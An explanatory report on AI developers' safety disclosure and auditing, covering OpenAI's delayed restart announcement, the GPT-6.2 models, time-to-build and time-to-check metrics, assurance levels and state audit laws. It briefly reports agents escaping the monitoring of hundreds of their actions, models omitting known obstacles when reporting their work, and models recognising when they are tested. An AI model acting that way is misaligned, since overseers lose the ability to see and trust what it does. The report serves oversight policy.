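OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce it for about three weeks, during which outsiders would have thought the pause was still in force. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood meanwhile published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found, among other weaknesses, a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

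GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the withheld model, came out on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated the same day, so the reporting lag was zero. The content is less reassuring: OpenAI wrote that its two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted by Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

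That resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which Jain had said was also less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken. OpenAI may have lowered its standard between September and November, or GPT-6.1 may have been far worse than GPT-6.2. To tell which, outsiders would need both models' results on the same test and the score that OpenAI required. Even good results would be weaker evidence than before, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested.

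Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also raising money when it launched the model, days before Anthropic's listing. There is no public evidence that the fundraising or the listing affected what OpenAI was willing to release.

Anthropic's pause in the general release of new advanced models, announced on 30 November, is too recent to judge. The company had completed its stock market listing about two weeks earlier, so the news could no longer deter buyers in the offering, though it could still cost shareholders money. Outsiders will learn more if a rival releases a stronger model during the pause, because Anthropic will then have to choose between maintaining the pause as promised and ending it to compete.

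## Disclosure and audits that would replace inference

Much of the uncertainty about corner-cutting would disappear if developers published a few dates from their own records and let an outsider check them. Under the most modest proposal, a company would publish two numbers per model, which it could do without anyone's agreement. Under the most demanding one, several teams of auditors would work inside the company permanently.

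### Time to build and time to check

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to publish two durations for each new model generation. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents it set in advance. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

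Developers would also publish a completion rule listing what they must finish before the next major step, such as training or releasing another model. The rule might require them to complete certain tests, review serious incidents, and resolve or explicitly accept each known uncertainty. An example with invented times shows how the rule and the two durations work together.

| | Model A | Model B |
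|---|---|---|
| Training starts | Day 0 | Day 160 |
| Ready for release | Day 150 | Day 250 |
| Time to build | 150 days | 90 days |
| Independent review ends | Day 195 | Day 310 |
| Time to check | 45 days | 60 days |
| Time to check ÷ time to build | 30% | 67% |

Suppose the developer's rule forbids it to start training a model until the review of the previous one is complete. The developer breaks this rule by starting to train Model B on day 160, 35 days before the review of Model A ends. The review of Model A raises ten serious questions. By day 250, the developer has settled six of them, but the review of Model B has raised eight more, so 12 are still open. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog "review debt".

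The rise from 30% to 67% is a warning that checking is falling behind, but 100% is not a meaningful threshold. A small update might take 20 days to build and 40 to check, a ratio of 200%, and cause no review debt if the developer waits for the result. Another developer might have a ratio of 10% and ignore everything the reviewers find. Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out that a review's length doesn't determine its quality. That is why they want the completion rule, not the ratio, to decide when a developer has to wait.

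Developers could manipulate both numbers. If the developer in the example called its first 40 days of work on Model B "research" and logged the start of training as day 200, it would appear to have followed its rule. The paper therefore proposes that an outside supervisor keep the raw logs and time each stage from the first training run. Until such a supervisor exists, developers would record the times themselves and publish their definitions. The size of the review team should be public too, because the time to check depends on it.

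Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they could benefit if developers adopted the idea. The idea would still give outsiders a testing time that is defined the same way for every model, which they lack today, but it would not show why that time had changed.

### Four levels of audit

Audits go further because someone other than the developer examines the records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much an auditor sees and how much it must take on trust. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates. The last column applies the levels to the signals outsiders now rely on.

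| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor can inspect | What it could observe directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Its own testing window and checkpoints |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of test logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff interviews | Whether the developer ran the tests it reported and followed its release rules; safety's share of computing power |
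| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model and process; internal messages about safety | Release decisions as they happen, and the reasons staff give each other |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this plus the hardware, with surprise inspections by several independent teams | Whether the developer has falsified records or hidden a model |

An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but not a gap between what the company writes and what it does. A January 2026 paper describes this level as the peak of current practice.

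AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could reliably establish corner-cutting, because an audit at that level can detect careless work, selectively reported results and departures from policy in the areas it samples. For example, an auditor with the test logs for GPT-4o could have determined whether OpenAI finished its tests before launch. The paper that proposes these levels recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It says AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

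A narrow audit can assess one model accurately and still give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this problem "portfolio blindness", where the auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company. An AAL-1 audit of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 would probably have missed the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

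No level can show what a developer would have done if its rivals had been slower. AAL-3 comes closest, because an auditor who reads internal messages can see whether managers mentioned a rival when they shortened a test. The public would still see only the auditor's report, so it would have to trust the auditor instead of the developer. Under the proposal, if a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

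### What the law asks of auditors

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's SB 53. Each large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

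The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has an auditor check, among other things, whether the developer complied with its own safety framework, which is the question in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Its report must describe any material deviation from the requirements, with an explanation and the "rationale". If a developer told its auditor that it had skipped a required test because of a competitor, that reason would belong in the report.

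Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, though the developer must keep that version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The audit also measures safety work only against the developer's own framework, even if that framework is lenient.

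California has regulated AI auditors without requiring audits. The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), lets only auditors on a state registry conduct "covered AI audits" from 2029. These are audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must list anything in scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in their access. A future evaluator in Apollo's position with Opus 4.6 would have to record its unfinished work if its assessment counted as a covered audit. But the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, SB 813, sets rules for outside organisations that verify compliance with state law.

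There is no federal equivalent, although DLA Piper reports that audits are under consideration in a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House that provides for independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The accord is voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

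### Evaluators inside the companies

Earlier that month, Amodei had promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first such evaluator, and in mid-October announced that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk teams.

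Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

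According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November that give them much narrower access. A six-person team from Apollo has four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce, a research organisation, has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

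thezvi concludes that this falls short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of them has the task of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo that a rival's launch had shortened a test, the public might therefore never hear of it, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. A second project with Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closer to the question of corner-cutting because it includes information on how test results affect release decisions.

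Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired also called the agreements a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" after seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord. That may be true, because the accord calls for less than Altman promised.

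Even METR's access at Anthropic doesn't include the power to stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this arrangement unfavourably with bank supervision, which Anthropic cites as its model. Bank supervisors don't depend on the bank for their pay, and they can escalate from a question to a warning to an order. They propose supervisors who could halt a short, published list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level.

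### Four records that would settle most disputes

Outsiders don't need everything an auditor sees. Four records, published for every major release, would settle many of the factual disputes of recent years.

| Record | What it should contain | A question it could have answered |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Each evaluator's first and last day, the checkpoints it received, and the time it was offered | How long did METR test GPT-5.6 Sol? |
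| Tests | A dated list of planned tests, marking any that the developer skipped, shortened or had not finished by launch | Did OpenAI finish testing GPT-4o? |
| Release date | Every planned date, when it changed and why | Did OpenAI bring GPT-5.2 forward because of Gemini 3? |
| Safety staff | Safety and total technical staff on the same day each year, under a fixed definition | How many safety researchers did OpenAI lose in 2024? |

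The hypothetical developer described earlier launches on 11 June, a day before a rival's event. Its test and release records would show whether it had cut its testing short. If the records show that it finished its planned tests on 1 June and never changed the launch date, it cut nothing. If they show that it moved the launch from 20 June to 11 June because of the rival's event and dropped three tests that its framework required, it cut corners because of competition.

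A developer could write a more flattering reason for a decision after the fact, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record important decisions before acting on them, including who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. The public would see a summary, while a supervisor kept the evidence and the objectors' names so that junior staff could object without being punished.

Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois act requires developers to include these four records in their launch reports.

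Researchers could also use the records to study the effect of competition statistically. The regression described earlier needs about 88 releases with comparable testing windows. At the 2026 pace of one flagship release every eight days, the industry would produce that many in just under two years.

### Objections

Companies can reasonably object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. A rival could learn something from a planned release date or a staffing plan, but much less if the developer published them after launch. A rival learns very little from the date METR received a checkpoint. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that secrecy in government reviews of AI models should protect specific technical findings, not the fact that a review took place, how long it lasted or how it ended.

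Security is a more serious concern, because each additional person with access to a model's inner workings is someone a thief could bribe or hack. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert) recommends giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. Auditors can also work on company premises, and the Illinois act lets developers restrict note-taking and copying. Brundage and colleagues describe secure hardware that lets an evaluator run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, but Anthropic and UK AISI had tried it only on small systems that were not in use. If evaluators see only what an agreed question requires, however, they are unlikely to discover problems that nobody thought to ask about.

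Auditors who depend on a developer for income have a reason to be lenient. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Independence can also be hard to judge. For example, Anthropic pays Accenture to work as an evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Illinois bars an auditor if either side has a "financial interest" in the other, a term the act's definitions don't cover. California's broader wording includes business relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. An earlier version of the California bill also barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars this only while they are working on the audit.

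METR avoids depending on developers for income by refusing payment for its evaluations, but the industry can't rely on donations for every audit. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a common fund that all developers pay into and an independent body manages, so that no developer could punish a critical auditor by cutting off its income.

Audits could also delay useful products. Keeping the rule in the example of Models A and B would have delayed Model B by at least 35 days, and a developer that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. The paper proposes making such rules binding only once a set number of developers have signed up. For government reviews, De Mooy proposes a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials can name a legal basis for holding it back. If audits had the same kind of limit, the period should start only when the auditor has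 full access. Otherwise, a developer could use it up by handing over documents late.

The Illinois audit causes almost no delay because it is annual and no launch has to wait for it. But it might not reveal a test skipped in January 2028 until early 2029, after the developer has released several more models.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies may comply only on paper. A developer can quietly remove the ten hardest tests from its list and then complete all 50 that remain. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 partly because auditing has no objective standards yet. She warned that a registry of auditors would lead to "inconsistent or questionable audit quality", Citizen Portal reports. She represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but she is right that registration alone doesn't make an auditor competent. California will publish a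 notice that registration is not an endorsement.

Auditors also need enough people to check more than the paperwork. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Suppose a developer was supposed to complete 100 safety steps and skipped five. An auditor who checks 20 steps at random has about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five, and checking 50 raises that to about 97%. If the developer chooses which steps the auditor sees, the chance can fall to zero, however many steps the auditor checks.

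An auditor can also look for signs that a company's safety process affects its decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count how many decisions changed after someone objected. They consider the number of halted launches a poor measure, because frequent halts may mean either careful supervision or bad preparation. If a developer records 200 objections in a year and changes nothing, its objectors have no influence on what it releases, however good its records are.
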